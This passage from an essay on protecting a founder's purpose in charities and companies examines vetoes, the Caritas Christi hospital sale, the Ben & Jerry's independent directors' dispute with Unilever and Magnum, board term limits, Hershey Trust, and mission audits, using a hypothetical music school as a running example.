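In the case Birt decided, the trustees proposed a plan in November 2019, the protector rejected it, and the trustees produced a new one in early 2021, which the protector approved. In the X Trusts, nearly nine years passed between the trustees' first proposals and the 2026 ruling, which decided only that the protectors could refuse. Briggs and Richards accepted that the possibility of deadlock is deliberately built into such a trust, though both sides have a duty to look for common ground. Birt left open whether a court could step in if a deadlock was causing real damage.

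Decisions about family money can usually wait, but a charity may need to sell a deteriorating building quickly. Lowe could name an arbitrator to settle disputes between the board and her niece. The arbitrator would have the final word on the most contested decisions, so Lowe would have to choose him as carefully as she chose her niece and arrange for a successor.

A protector who never replies can do as much damage as one who always refuses. The X Trusts required written consent, so silence had the same effect as a refusal. Counting silence as consent would be as risky here as with the school district's veto. It would be safer to pass the decision to a named substitute after sixty days, or sooner in an emergency.

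### When the veto holder needs the money

In 2010 the Archbishop of Boston had to decide whether to approve the sale of six Catholic hospitals to a private-equity firm. He no longer controlled their nonprofit parent, Caritas Christi, but its bylaws still required his approval for any sale of a substantial part of its assets. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010), Caritas was likely to run out of cash within about three years. Two national Catholic hospital systems had declined to take it over. The buyer, Steward Health Care, offered about $495 million, mostly by assuming debts and pension obligations.

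The archbishop approved the sale on 27 August 2010. The hospitals' Catholic identity now depended on a contract in which Steward promised to follow Catholic rules on medical care. Steward could end that promise if it decided that any of those rules had become materially burdensome, but it would then have to give $25 million, about 5% of the purchase price, to a charity of the archdiocese's choice.

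The archdiocese also had money at stake. A church trust ran the largest of the underfunded pension plans, and Caritas was not legally liable for the shortfall. John McDonough, a public health professor at Harvard, told Fraga (2024), in *Activists who tried saving Catholic hospitals not surprised by owner's bankruptcy*, that the archdiocese was in a severe financial crisis because of the clergy abuse scandal and its pensions. The attorney general examined whether the archbishop had met his duty of loyalty to Caritas and concluded that he had, because the pension money also benefited the hospitals' employees. She negotiated further conditions on the buyer, as other attorneys general later did with OpenAI.

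This is hard to call a betrayal, because the attorney general found that if Caritas had remained a charity, it would probably have had to close at least one hospital and leave about 13,000 people with underfunded pensions. Catholic activists who opposed the sale argued that its finances were already recovering. But even if the archbishop made the right choice, the church's own debts made refusing costly for him.

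Steward went bankrupt in May 2024, and the buyers of its hospitals could decide whether to keep the Catholic rules. WBUR's *Some ex-Steward hospitals are abandoning their Catholic roots. Here's what it means* (2024) reported that new owners had dropped the rules at three former Caritas hospitals and kept them at one. The archdiocese asked the three hospitals to change their names and return their crosses and statues. Carney Hospital, which had opened as a Catholic hospital in 1863, closed.

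Contracts of this kind have a mixed record elsewhere. Health Progress counted 21 Catholic hospitals sold to non-Catholic systems, 10 of which stayed Catholic by agreement with the local bishop. The count does not show how long those agreements will last. An agreement with a buyer is also weaker than a veto over the sale if the buyer can pay to end the agreement or could go bankrupt.

Lowe could reduce this risk by giving the veto to someone with no financial ties to the school and requiring a court to approve any payment connected with its use. She should also bar the holder from permanently giving up the veto, which the X Trusts allowed their protectors to do.

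## Ben and Jerry's: directors the owner could not dismiss

Steward Health Care could pay $25 million to get out of its promise to the Archdiocese of Boston. Unilever, a maker of food and household goods, accepted much stricter terms when it bought the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Most of the company's directors would choose their own successors, and Unilever could not dismiss them. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call such directors mission guardians because they can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' profit. They argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's harmed both the mission and the profit.

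### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and combined ice cream with progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. Unilever (2000) announced an offer of $43.60 a share, or $326 million. The founders said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped the company would expand its role in society under Unilever.

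The new board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who were initially drawn from the old board. The independent directors elected their colleagues and successors by majority vote. Unilever had to remove an independent director if most of the independent directors asked in writing, and it promised not to remove any otherwise. Terms lasted one year, with no limit on renewals.

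| Decision | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choosing and removing independent directors | The independent directors |
| Appointing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finances, staff and daily operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block changes that harmed the brand's integrity |
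| Dividing up the company's donations | The board |
| Preserving and extending the social mission | Mainly the board, working with the chief executive |
| Everything else | Unilever |

Unilever's chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, later said that perpetuity distinguished this deal from other purchases of socially responsible businesses: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation appears in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief the foundation filed jointly with the independent directors.

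For twenty years the directors and Unilever argued in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected because it would damage the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. They also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. These accounts come from the directors' lawsuits, but they describe the kind of dispute the board was designed for. Unilever wanted to save money and the directors refused, at a cost that was small for a company of its size.

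### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop those sales. In July 2020, two years after Anuradha Mittal became its chair, the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's said that selling in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

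The announcement also promised that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this promise against the board's wishes. Keeping it while leaving the West Bank would have been hard because, according to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law does not let a company sell in the rest of Israel and refuse to sell in the settlements.

More than thirty American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's main fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into struggling companies and presses for changes, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott. He joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

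By then Unilever had settled Zinger's lawsuit. In June 2022 it gave him the rights to run the business permanently in Israel and the West Bank under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, though not its English one. The independent directors sued the next month and settled in December. Zinger kept the business, but Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it also agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

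### Money, staff and a new owner

Unilever rejected the first two groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. They later added an allegation that it had stopped a post criticising Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

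In March 2025 Unilever told the directors that it intended to replace Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's. The directors say an executive had warned him a year earlier to "fix your board" or lose his job, and that Unilever gave them four days to respond to its plan. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily. The directors could not have kept him even with more consultation, because the final decision was Unilever's.

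Unilever also put pressure on the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity it had paid more than $68 million over twenty-four years. It demanded an audit, then stopped the payments in June 2025, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing.

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, and kept just under 20% of it. Within days Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. The limit disqualified Mittal and two colleagues, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight members had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum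 also blocked Chris Miller, a former employee the independent directors had chosen to join them.

Magnum says the changes were standard corporate governance and consistent with the merger agreement. The directors reply that the agreement set no maximum tenure and that disqualifying a director amounts to removing her. The directors seem to have the better argument about the tenure rule, at least as it applied to people already serving. A ban on dismissal does not protect directors if the owner can decide who is eligible after they take office.

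Judge Kevin Castel has not yet ruled on that question. On 21 August 2026 he dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments. At the time of the sale, Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. But Castel concluded that the agreement's list of board powers was exhaustive and did not include suing in the company's name.

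Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). In September Magnum accused Mittal, who was already suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). On 1 December 2026 the main lawsuit was continuing, and the foundation was preparing to close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum disputes the foundation's account (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*).

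### The charge of "double trouble"

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much, whereas critics usually expect them to do too little because they will give in to the investors who supply the money. Investors cannot replace the guardians, and nobody can pay them according to how well they serve a mission as open-ended as benefiting society. Guardians may therefore harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter think Ben & Jerry's directors did both, since Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and Zinger went from holding a temporary licence to owning the business. They interpret the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 similarly.

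Their remedy is a dismissal clause, often called a kill switch, that lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's investors can. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

Two failures are weak evidence about guardians in general. Fried and Reiter find only three companies where guardians can override investors and the two sides' aims conflict sharply. They leave out Novo Nordisk and Hershey, where the controlling foundation and trust have aims that mostly fit with profit. This makes sense for studying severe conflict, but it selects the companies where guardians are most likely to fight investors.

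### How much did investors lose?

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in a very short period around the July 2021 announcement. This was about thirty times what Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's, but 6% or 7% of its market value of roughly $150 billion. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, but do not estimate how much of the fall each event caused. For the size of the fall, they cite a Business Insider story of 22 July headlined "Unilever Dips 6% as Rising Commodity Prices Cut Into Margin Outlook".

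Losing the whole brand could hardly have cost $10 billion. Ben & Jerry's now sells somewhat more than $1 billion of ice cream a year, so at two or three times annual sales the business would be worth perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion. The decision could have caused the rest of the fall only if investors expected customers to boycott other Unilever products, such as soap and mayonnaise. Some investors probably did, but higher costs are a simpler explanation for much of it.

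Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives larger figures, including a fall of more than a fifth over six months. That period runs into January 2022, when Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business also upset investors. Gioino also puts the value of the shares the pension funds sold at almost $1 billion. Other investors bought those shares, so this was not a loss of that amount.

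A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the days between the announcement and the results. Without that comparison, nobody can attribute the full $10 billion to the decision, though it is reasonable to conclude that it harmed Unilever through lawsuits, settlement payments, lost management time and a lower share price.

### Would the mission have done better without them?

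If the directors had never objected, Zinger would probably have renewed his licence and kept selling in the West Bank. He still sells there, so the directors' decision to end those sales did not increase them. Ben & Jerry's did lose the right to refuse a later renewal as a result, but Unilever had already shown that it would not let the directors use that right.

The damage to the board's other work was probably greater. By late January 2026 the independent directors had left and the foundation had lost its funding. Fried and Reiter are right that the 2021 decision started this conflict. Nobody on the board had a strong reason to ask whether one licence was worth risking everything else the board protected.

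But a fair assessment should also include the twenty years before 2021. If the directors' account is right, a board without their powers would have lost the Waterbury factory and might have accepted cheaper ingredients. The merger agreement guaranteed donations for only ten years, but they continued for well over twenty. Without independent directors, Unilever could have stopped them much sooner. The independent directors therefore probably helped the mission more than they hurt it, though they would have helped it more if they had avoided the fight over Israel or lost it gracefully.

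That judgement depends partly on what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that the company historically took up causes such as farming, the environment and charity, and that its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the articles also included eliminating injustices in "international communities", and the merger agreement allowed the mission to evolve in ways consistent with its history. The documents do not establish whether the decision on the West Bank was drift by a self-selecting board or legitimate adaptation.

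The directors blame the later damage on Unilever, which they say broke its promises, rather than on their own decision. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the dispute was about whether the brand would continue to take stands "that not everybody agrees with". If controversy is part of the mission, angry investors do not prove that the directors failed. Fried and Reiter accept this about harm to investors, but a board that takes a stand it cannot enforce may still leave its cause worse off.

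Jochanan Senf, who became chief executive in 2025, told Brady that Ben & Jerry's can pursue its mission under the current arrangement, and pointed to campaigns such as its support for refugees in Britain. Sales grew by about 9% in the first nine months of 2026, which shows that the business is healthy, but the important test will be whether the new directors can block something Magnum wants.

### Getting round a board that cannot be dismissed

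For twenty-five years Unilever did not dismiss any independent director against the board's wishes, and it rarely needed to. The chief executive worked for Unilever, so he could add a sentence to the board's announcement and leave out statements the board wanted. Unilever could sell the Israeli business even though the directors claimed a veto over how others used the brand, and it could withhold money from the foundation. When it separated the ice-cream business, the directors came under a new owner that was less prominent and perhaps freer to confront them.

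The directors had strong rights over appointments and removals but weak rights over everything those appointments were meant to protect. Like the Missouri Baptists at Windermere, they had no effective power to stop an amendment that undid their rights. Cohen and Greenfield could have asked Unilever to require the board's consent for any change in the bylaws or sale of the brand's rights, to give the directors an express right to sue in the company's name, and to give the foundation a large endowment instead of yearly payments. Unilever might then have offered less than $43.60 a share or bought another company.

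A dismissal clause would have worked badly at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever owned all the shares, so it could have dismissed the directors at will even if the clause required 90% of investors to agree. Such a clause gives guardians some protection only when a company has many investors who might disagree. Even then, fear of dismissal might stop guardians from blocking a factory closure as readily as it stops them from starting a reckless boycott, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the clause makes guardians more likely to do too little. It might be better to let an independent arbitrator remove a guardian for serious misconduct or for acting clearly outside the written mission.

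Harbour Street has no shareholders, but it could face a similar problem. Suppose Lowe had left the school no money, and a concert promoter agreed to pay its bills and choose its head, while five self-selecting directors protected the free lessons. The promoter could not dismiss the directors, but it could appoint a head who preferred concerts and send the money late whenever the directors complained. If the directors instead had Lowe's $6 million in their own fund and the right to hire the head, they could refuse the promoter's demands and still pay the violin teacher.

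## Term limits and scheduled mission reviews

Magnum used a nine-year limit on service to push three directors off the board of Ben & Jerry's. Nonprofits, though, usually adopt such limits because volunteers hate telling a colleague to leave. Keith Whitaker, who advises wealthy families, says in Philanthropy Roundtable's chapter on governance that a board is easier to grow than to shrink, because people are hard to remove once they have joined. A term limit makes their departure automatic. It doesn't control what directors decide while they serve, so some founders also require regularly scheduled mission reviews, which check whether the organisation still does what its founding document says.

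### Terms, limits and staggering

A term is the time a director serves before somebody has to choose her again, and a term limit caps how many terms she can serve. Staggered terms end in different years. A board can have terms without limits. If the Harbour Street Music School elected directors to three-year terms with no limit, a well-liked director could win ten elections and serve for thirty years.

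Section 5220 of California's Corporations Code, reprinted by Counsel Stack, limits an elected director's term to six years at a charity without members and four years at a charity with them. The term is one year if the articles and bylaws do not specify its length. The section permits staggered terms and sets no limit on re-election. Unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise, a director whose term has expired stays until someone elects her successor, so a board can keep a colleague for years by not holding an election. The maximums do not apply to directors appointed by a designator, who serve for whatever term the bylaws set. In Scotland, a trustee whose charity sets no term can stay until she resigns, dies or is removed, according to the charity regulator OSCR's guidance, *Reaching the end of a term as a charity trustee* (2025).

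Nine years is a common recommended maximum for a trustee's service. The latest edition of the Charity Governance Code, a voluntary standard for charities in England and Wales, recommends fixed terms adding up to no more than nine years unless there are exceptional reasons (Good Governance Steering Group, 2025). A board that wants to keep someone longer should review the reappointment rigorously and explain it in the annual report. Charities that follow the code can depart from its practices if they explain what they do instead, an approach called "apply or explain" (Charity Governance Code, *Good governance helps charities achieve their goals*). The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits also recommends at most nine consecutive years. However, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported in 2026 that 22% of trustees had served for more than ten years.

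Recent surveys suggest that most American nonprofits have term limits for board members. *Nonprofit Board Member Term Limits*, by the investment adviser CAPTRUST, reports that 66% had them in 2025. In a 2025–26 survey of 63 foundations by C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group, 75% had limits, most often three consecutive three-year terms. Among nonprofits generally, two three-year terms are the most common arrangement, according to BoardSource's *Board Governance Best Practices for Nonprofit Organizations*. Nonprofits that answer these surveys may be better run than most, so the true share could be lower.

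Canadian charities seem less strict. In a May 2026 survey described in CICP's *Board Recruitment, Renewal, and Resilience*, 41% had no term limit for directors, and only 40% said they always followed the limit they had. Difficulty recruiting is probably one reason. Of the charities surveyed, 58% had an empty board seat, and 63% of the small ones found it hard to recruit directors, compared with 40% of the large ones. One respondent complained that directors stay on "for much longer than is healthy" because nobody can find replacements.

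### How quickly control can change

Suppose Lowe had given Harbour Street a board of nine trustees, let the school district appoint all of them, and barred the district from removing a trustee before her term ended. A new superintendent decides that Lowe's endowment should pay for the district's own music classes, and he appoints only people who agree. The table shows how long he must wait for a majority, and for the two-thirds that many charities require to amend their articles.

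| How the nine seats open | Seats he fills | Majority (five seats) | Two-thirds (six seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms | 9 a year | First year | First year |
| Three-year terms, staggered | 3 a year | Second year | Second year |
| Six-year terms, staggered | 1 and 2 in alternate years | Third or fourth year | Fourth year |
| Staggered three-year terms, with reappointment by custom up to nine years | 1 a year | Fifth year | Sixth year |
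| Three-year terms, all ending together | 9 every third year | Next election | Next election |

With staggered three-year terms, the superintendent fills three of the nine seats in the first year and holds a majority of six by the second. With six-year terms, the nine seats can't be spread evenly, so one seat opens in some years and two in others. If two open first, he holds two seats in the first year, three in the second and a majority of five in the third. If one opens first, he holds one, three and then four, and reaches a majority only in the fourth year.

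Under staggered three-year terms, a two-thirds rule delays amendments no longer than a simple majority rule, because his fifth and sixth appointees join the board at the same time. Lowe could delay amendments for another year by requiring seven of the nine votes.

These delays help only if someone can use them. Southern Baptist moderates lost Southeastern Seminary despite having eight years. The Sierra Club's defenders needed only a few months because they could win a vote. At Harbour Street, the remaining directors could use the delay to ask a court or the attorney general to protect the endowment, but they would need to recognise the danger in the first year.

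The superintendent could also try to get around the terms. Without Lowe's ban on early removal, he could replace all nine directors immediately. If he could enlarge the board, he could add ten seats and fill them with allies the same day.

Staggered terms protect a self-selecting board less, because a group needs a majority before it controls appointments. A faction with four of nine seats needs one more, and staggered three-year terms give it three chances a year to win one. It can then replace its four opponents within three years by declining to re-elect them, which they can delay but don't have the votes to prevent.

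A more ordinary reason to stagger terms is to keep a board from losing most of its experience at once. Bill Altavilla, an adviser at CAPTRUST, sits on a board where four directors, a majority, joined in the same year and were due to leave together. The board offered them two more years, and two of them accepted. In California, the board would have had to re-elect them, because an amendment cannot lengthen a term that a director is already serving. CAPTRUST recommends replacing no more than a third of a board each year.

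### Losing the people who remember

A term limit that removes an entrenched director can also remove the last person who knew the founder. Suppose Harbour Street's first board consists of nine of Lowe's friends, and a nine-year limit is phased in so that one of them leaves each year. Her friends lose their majority in the fifth year and are all gone after nine. Without the limit, a director who joined at fifty might still be explaining Lowe's reasons at eighty. In the earlier formula for lost fidelity, halving directors' time on the board doubles the number of times one group has to pass the purpose to the next.

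Philanthropy Roundtable therefore suggests fixed terms, without necessarily limiting how many a director can serve, so that a board can drop a director who has lost interest and keep one who understands the donor. Some boards limit only how long someone can be chair. The chapter also recommends including younger people on the first board, which would spread out the departures without forcing anyone to leave early.

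Directors can also pass on what they know by overlapping with their successors. The Samuel Roberts Noble Foundation in Oklahoma appoints non-voting directors who attend every board meeting, and some later become full directors. A founder could similarly let directors keep attending without a vote after their terms end. Lowe's friends, for example, could explain to their successors what she had wanted.

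Term limits work best against a person whose influence depends on keeping a board seat. Altavilla describes boards that gave a seat to a major donor, found that he was holding the organisation back, and felt too indebted to ask him to leave. Limits do much less to change a taste that board members share. The chamber-music enthusiasts on Harbour Street's board could all leave when their terms end and elect other chamber-music enthusiasts to replace them. By then the school's head, who has no term limit, would remember more of its history than any director, so she could more easily tell the board what the school has always done.

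### Evidence from company boards

Few large American companies limit directors' terms. Spencer Stuart, a recruitment firm, reported term limits on 9% of S&P 500 boards in 2024, and *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) described them as still rare. Even so, researchers have mostly studied tenure at companies, because companies disclose how long their directors have served and have a share price.

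In *Zombie Board* (2018), Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found that the value of American companies rose with their directors' average tenure up to roughly nine or ten years, and then fell. Their explanation is that directors first learn the business and later become too comfortable with its managers. But a company's performance might affect how long directors stay, so Huang and Hilary also examined companies where an outside director had died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise if the death moved average tenure closer to the nine-to-ten-year peak and to fall if it moved tenure further away. This is better evidence than the simple comparison of tenure and value, because sudden deaths are close to random.

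Dou, Sahgal and Zhang (2015) were more favourable to long service in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?* Companies with a larger share of long-serving outside directors paid their chief executives less, were more likely to dismiss them after poor results, and were less likely to deliberately misreport earnings. The long-serving directors also attended more meetings. Perhaps the directors who stay longest are the conscientious ones, in which case forcing them out would lose their diligence as well as their experience.

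Neither study supports a nine-year limit, even for companies. If every director leaves after exactly nine years and the departures are evenly spaced, the average director at any moment has served only four and a half years. To reach an average of nine, directors would have to serve about eighteen years.

The finding most likely to apply to nonprofits is that long service can make directors too comfortable with managers, since this doesn't depend on having shareholders. The best length of service may be quite different for nonprofits. A company can usually replace an experienced director with someone else who knows the industry, but only a limited number of people knew a charity's dead founder. Share prices also don't measure whether a board is keeping to a purpose. For example, a music school whose directors have the ideal tenure could run efficiently and still teach fewer children every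 year.

### Hershey's ten-year limit

Milton and Catherine Hershey created a trust in 1909 to found and endow a school for disadvantaged children in Pennsylvania. The trust came to control their chocolate company. According to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*, by 2016 the trust had a $12 billion endowment for a school of about 2,000 children, and the same people sat on the boards of the school and of the Hershey Trust Company, which managed the money.

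Robert Reese, a former director, accused the board of financial irregularities in 2011. He withdrew the charges when the board did not retain him, but the state attorney general's office kept investigating, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*. A 2013 agreement restricted directors' pay and the number of posts they could hold at related organisations. Hershey Trust Company stressed when announcing the agreement that the attorney general had not found enough evidence to establish a breach of duty.

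The dispute resumed within three years. In February 2016 the attorney general's office wrote to the board about "apparent violations" of the 2013 agreement and demanded that three directors leave, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. All three had stayed past a ten-year limit that Fortune (2016) called "customary". The board had also spent more than $3.6 million on lawyers who investigated its own members for possible insider trading and a conflict of interest, and cleared them.

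A new agreement in July 2016 made the ten-year limit a formal rule, with one possible extra year for exceptional circumstances. FOX43 (2016), which published the attorney general's announcement, listed five directors who had to retire, three by the end of 2016 and two by the end of 2017. The board also had to give the attorney general thirty days' notice before electing anyone, including a description of the candidate's ties to existing directors. This gave the office time to object, but the announcement did not mention a power to veto candidates.

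Enforcing the overdue limit meant replacing much of the board quickly. The agreement called for the board to grow from ten to thirteen members, and another director had just resigned, so Fortune counted nine openings. Whoever influenced those nine appointments could influence the majority for years. A rival, Mondelez, was trying to buy the chocolate company, and Bill Brill, a former member of the school's alumni board, expected directors with financial backgrounds to judge offers mainly in financial terms.

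The agreement did little to protect dissenters. Directors serve one-year terms for up to ten years, so a majority can decline to re-elect every critic at a single annual election. A founder could have limited long service and made dissent less risky by choosing longer terms with the same ten-year maximum.

The limit has at least produced openings. Hershey Trust Company's *News & Updates* lists the election of three new directors in January 2026. Maria Kraus, who graduated from the school in 1989, joined the board in 2018 and has chaired it since 2024, according to Hershey Trust Company's *Board of Directors*. The ten-year rule will require her to leave in 2028, or in 2029 if the board grants her the extra year.

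Hershey is good evidence that a customary limit needs someone to enforce it, because the directors began to leave only after an official threatened to sue. It is much weaker evidence that limits protect a mission. The disputes were mostly about pay, conflicts of interest and overlong service, and changes in the board's membership do not show whether the school became better for its pupils. When the attorney general's office made the agreement, the attorney general, Kathleen Kane, was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it. She resigned after her conviction. Two career lawyers from the office's charities section handled the Hershey case, which may be why her prosecution did not stop it.

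### Duke's reading and Templeton's audit

James Duke, who made his fortune in tobacco and electricity, required the trustees of the Duke Endowment to read its entire founding document aloud once a year. Eugene Cochrane, a former president of the endowment, told Philanthropy Roundtable that they do this at their February meeting and that it takes about 45 minutes. Duke's document is unusually suited to this because it names what the endowment should support, including four colleges and universities, along with hospitals, orphaned children and rural Methodist churches in the Carolinas. A trustee who listens carefully can notice if the budget has dropped one of them.

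A yearly reading costs almost nothing and needs no reviewer, but the listeners are the same people who made the decisions, and it produces no finding that outsiders could act on. A board that had lost interest in rural churches could read about them every February and still spend the money elsewhere, though the trustees could hardly claim to have forgotten the instruction. Harbour Street's directors never forgot that the school was for poor children. If they had heard Lowe's words every year, they would have agreed with them and still approved another concert budget.

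The Daniels Fund's bylaws set aside time at each annual meeting to discuss Bill Daniels and his approach to giving, and every year one director prepares a presentation on what he wanted. New directors sign a promise to set aside their own preferences. Most of the directors have recorded their memories of Daniels on video. The recordings will preserve some of what departing directors know, but they won't cover questions that nobody thought to ask.

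The John Templeton Foundation, created by the investor John Templeton, has outsiders review its grants every five years. Its board selects three organisations that work in fields Templeton cared about, and each picks one of its own people as an auditor. The foundation makes sure the auditors understand its principles and Templeton's intentions. They examine the grants of the previous five years, decide whether those grants honoured his intentions, and report to the board. The board then reports to the foundation's members, who include family representatives and winners of the Templeton Prize.

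The board has a lot of influence over this audit because it chooses the organisations, which may hope for grants from the foundation, and receives the report before the members do. Letting each organisation choose its own auditor is a partial safeguard, because it stops the board from appointing three friends. The members could provide a stronger check, since they elect the board and could replace trustees after a bad report. This would be easier if the auditors reported to them directly.

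Philanthropy Roundtable does not mention what proportion of unsuitable grants would count as failure, or any penalty for the officers who approved them. It also does not describe any case in which an audit led the foundation to cancel a programme or dismiss anyone. Its evidence that the audit works is the experience of Heather Dill, the foundation's president and Templeton's granddaughter. She says the main benefit comes before the audit, because managers who know they will have to convince an auditor reread the governing documents and Templeton's books, and keep asking what he would have wanted.

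Dill is well placed to know how her staff behave, but she is describing her own foundation's system. Better evidence would be a list of grants that managers turned down because they expected an auditor to object. She also warns that the process does not suit every organisation, because it takes staff and record-keeping. A small school, for example, could hardly justify three auditors.

In the C3 survey, 92% of foundations assessed the effectiveness of their boards, and the Charity Governance Code recommends that large charities have an outside evaluation every three years. These evaluations mostly examine how well the board works, including its skills and meetings, so a board can score well while pursuing the wrong purpose.

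### What a bad review should trigger

Thomas Roe, a South Carolina businessman who supported free-market causes, named two organisations he trusted, the Mont Pelerin Society and the Philadelphia Society, as watchdogs over his foundation. Its governing documents let them sue if it departs from his intentions. They also receive a grant every year, which gives them a reason to monitor the foundation. Philanthropy Roundtable acknowledges that a court might not let them sue and that the watchdogs could also drift from his intentions. The grants might also make them reluctant to challenge the board that pays them, unless the documents fix the amount.

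Hershey's agreements with the attorney general come closest to a review with consequences. The school must send the attorney general's office yearly reports on matters such as the pupils it admits and their safety, and the office can go to court. In 2016 the office investigated whether the board had complied with the 2013 agreement, and five directors lost their seats as a result. The investigation did not cover whether the school had drifted from its founders' purpose.

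For Harbour Street, the baseline the reviewer used would matter as much as her powers. If the fall from 200 children to 40 happened steadily over fifteen years, the school lost about eleven children a year. A reviewer who compared the first year with the year before would see a drop of about 5%, which could easily be chance. After five years the number would be about 147, or 27% below the original, but a director who joined then would think it was normal. Under a nine-year limit, there might be nobody left from the first board to correct her by the time the number reached 100. The review should compare each year with the figures Lowe knew.

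Lowe could let the local children's charity pick a reviewer every three years, whose report would go to the board and both outside appointers at the same time. If the number of children in free lessons had fallen by more than a fifth since her death, the board would have to explain why publicly within ninety days. It might have a good answer, such as that it now lent instruments instead because the district taught every child for free. If the reviewer rejected the answer and found no improvement a year later, the outside appointers, who already choose two of the five directors, could fill the next vacancy among the other three seats and gain a majority.

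The penalty makes it important to choose the measure carefully. A board that had to keep 160 children in lessons could give each of them ten minutes a week in a crowded room and spend the savings on concerts. The reviewer should visit classes and talk to parents as well as count pupils. Lowe should also require both appointers' consent to any change in the review, so that the directors most likely to fail it can't abolish it the year before it is due.

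## What statistical studies of nonprofit boards show

American charities list their directors on a public tax return called Form 990, so researchers can follow thousands of boards from year to year. They have mostly studied who sits on a board and how active the board is. Few have compared boards by who chose the directors, and the most direct comparisons come from public pension funds.

### A charity's first business executive

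Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, examined what changes at a charity after its first business executive joins the board. They used a commercial database of careers to identify executives, whom they defined as anyone who had held a post in a company or a partnership, such as a law firm. In tax returns from 2010 to 2021, they found 5,442 charities that had no executive on the board for at least two years and then appointed one who stayed for at least two years. They matched each with a charity of similar size, finances and field that never had an executive on its board but appointed a new director in the same year.

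This is an event study, which lines up the charities by the year of the appointment and compares what happened before and after. If donations rose by 15% at charities with a new executive and by 3% at the matched charities, the estimated effect would be about 12%. The table shows the estimates over the year of the appointment and the two years after it.

| Outcome | Change compared with matched charities |
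|---|---|
| Donations and grants, excluding government grants | +12% |
| Fees and other income from programmes | +4% |
| Total revenue | +10% |
| Spending on fundraising | +13% |
| Spending on programmes | +4% |
| Volunteers | +12% |
| Average pay of the five best-paid employees | +5% |
| Programmes' share of all spending | No clear change |
| Chance of having revised the mission statement | +16.5 percentage points |
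| Chance of having started a new programme | +1.4 percentage points |

Wang and Elfenbein also measured how much the meaning of each mission statement had changed since the year before the appointment. This "semantic distance" rose by 3 to 4 percentage points more at charities with a new executive, a difference they call modest. But the average includes many charities that did not change their statements. If all the extra distance came from the extra sixth of charities that revised their statements, those statements would have changed by about 20 points on average.

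A distance score also doesn't show which words matter. If the Harbour Street Music School deleted "free" from its promise of free lessons, the text would hardly change, but the school would have abandoned its purpose.

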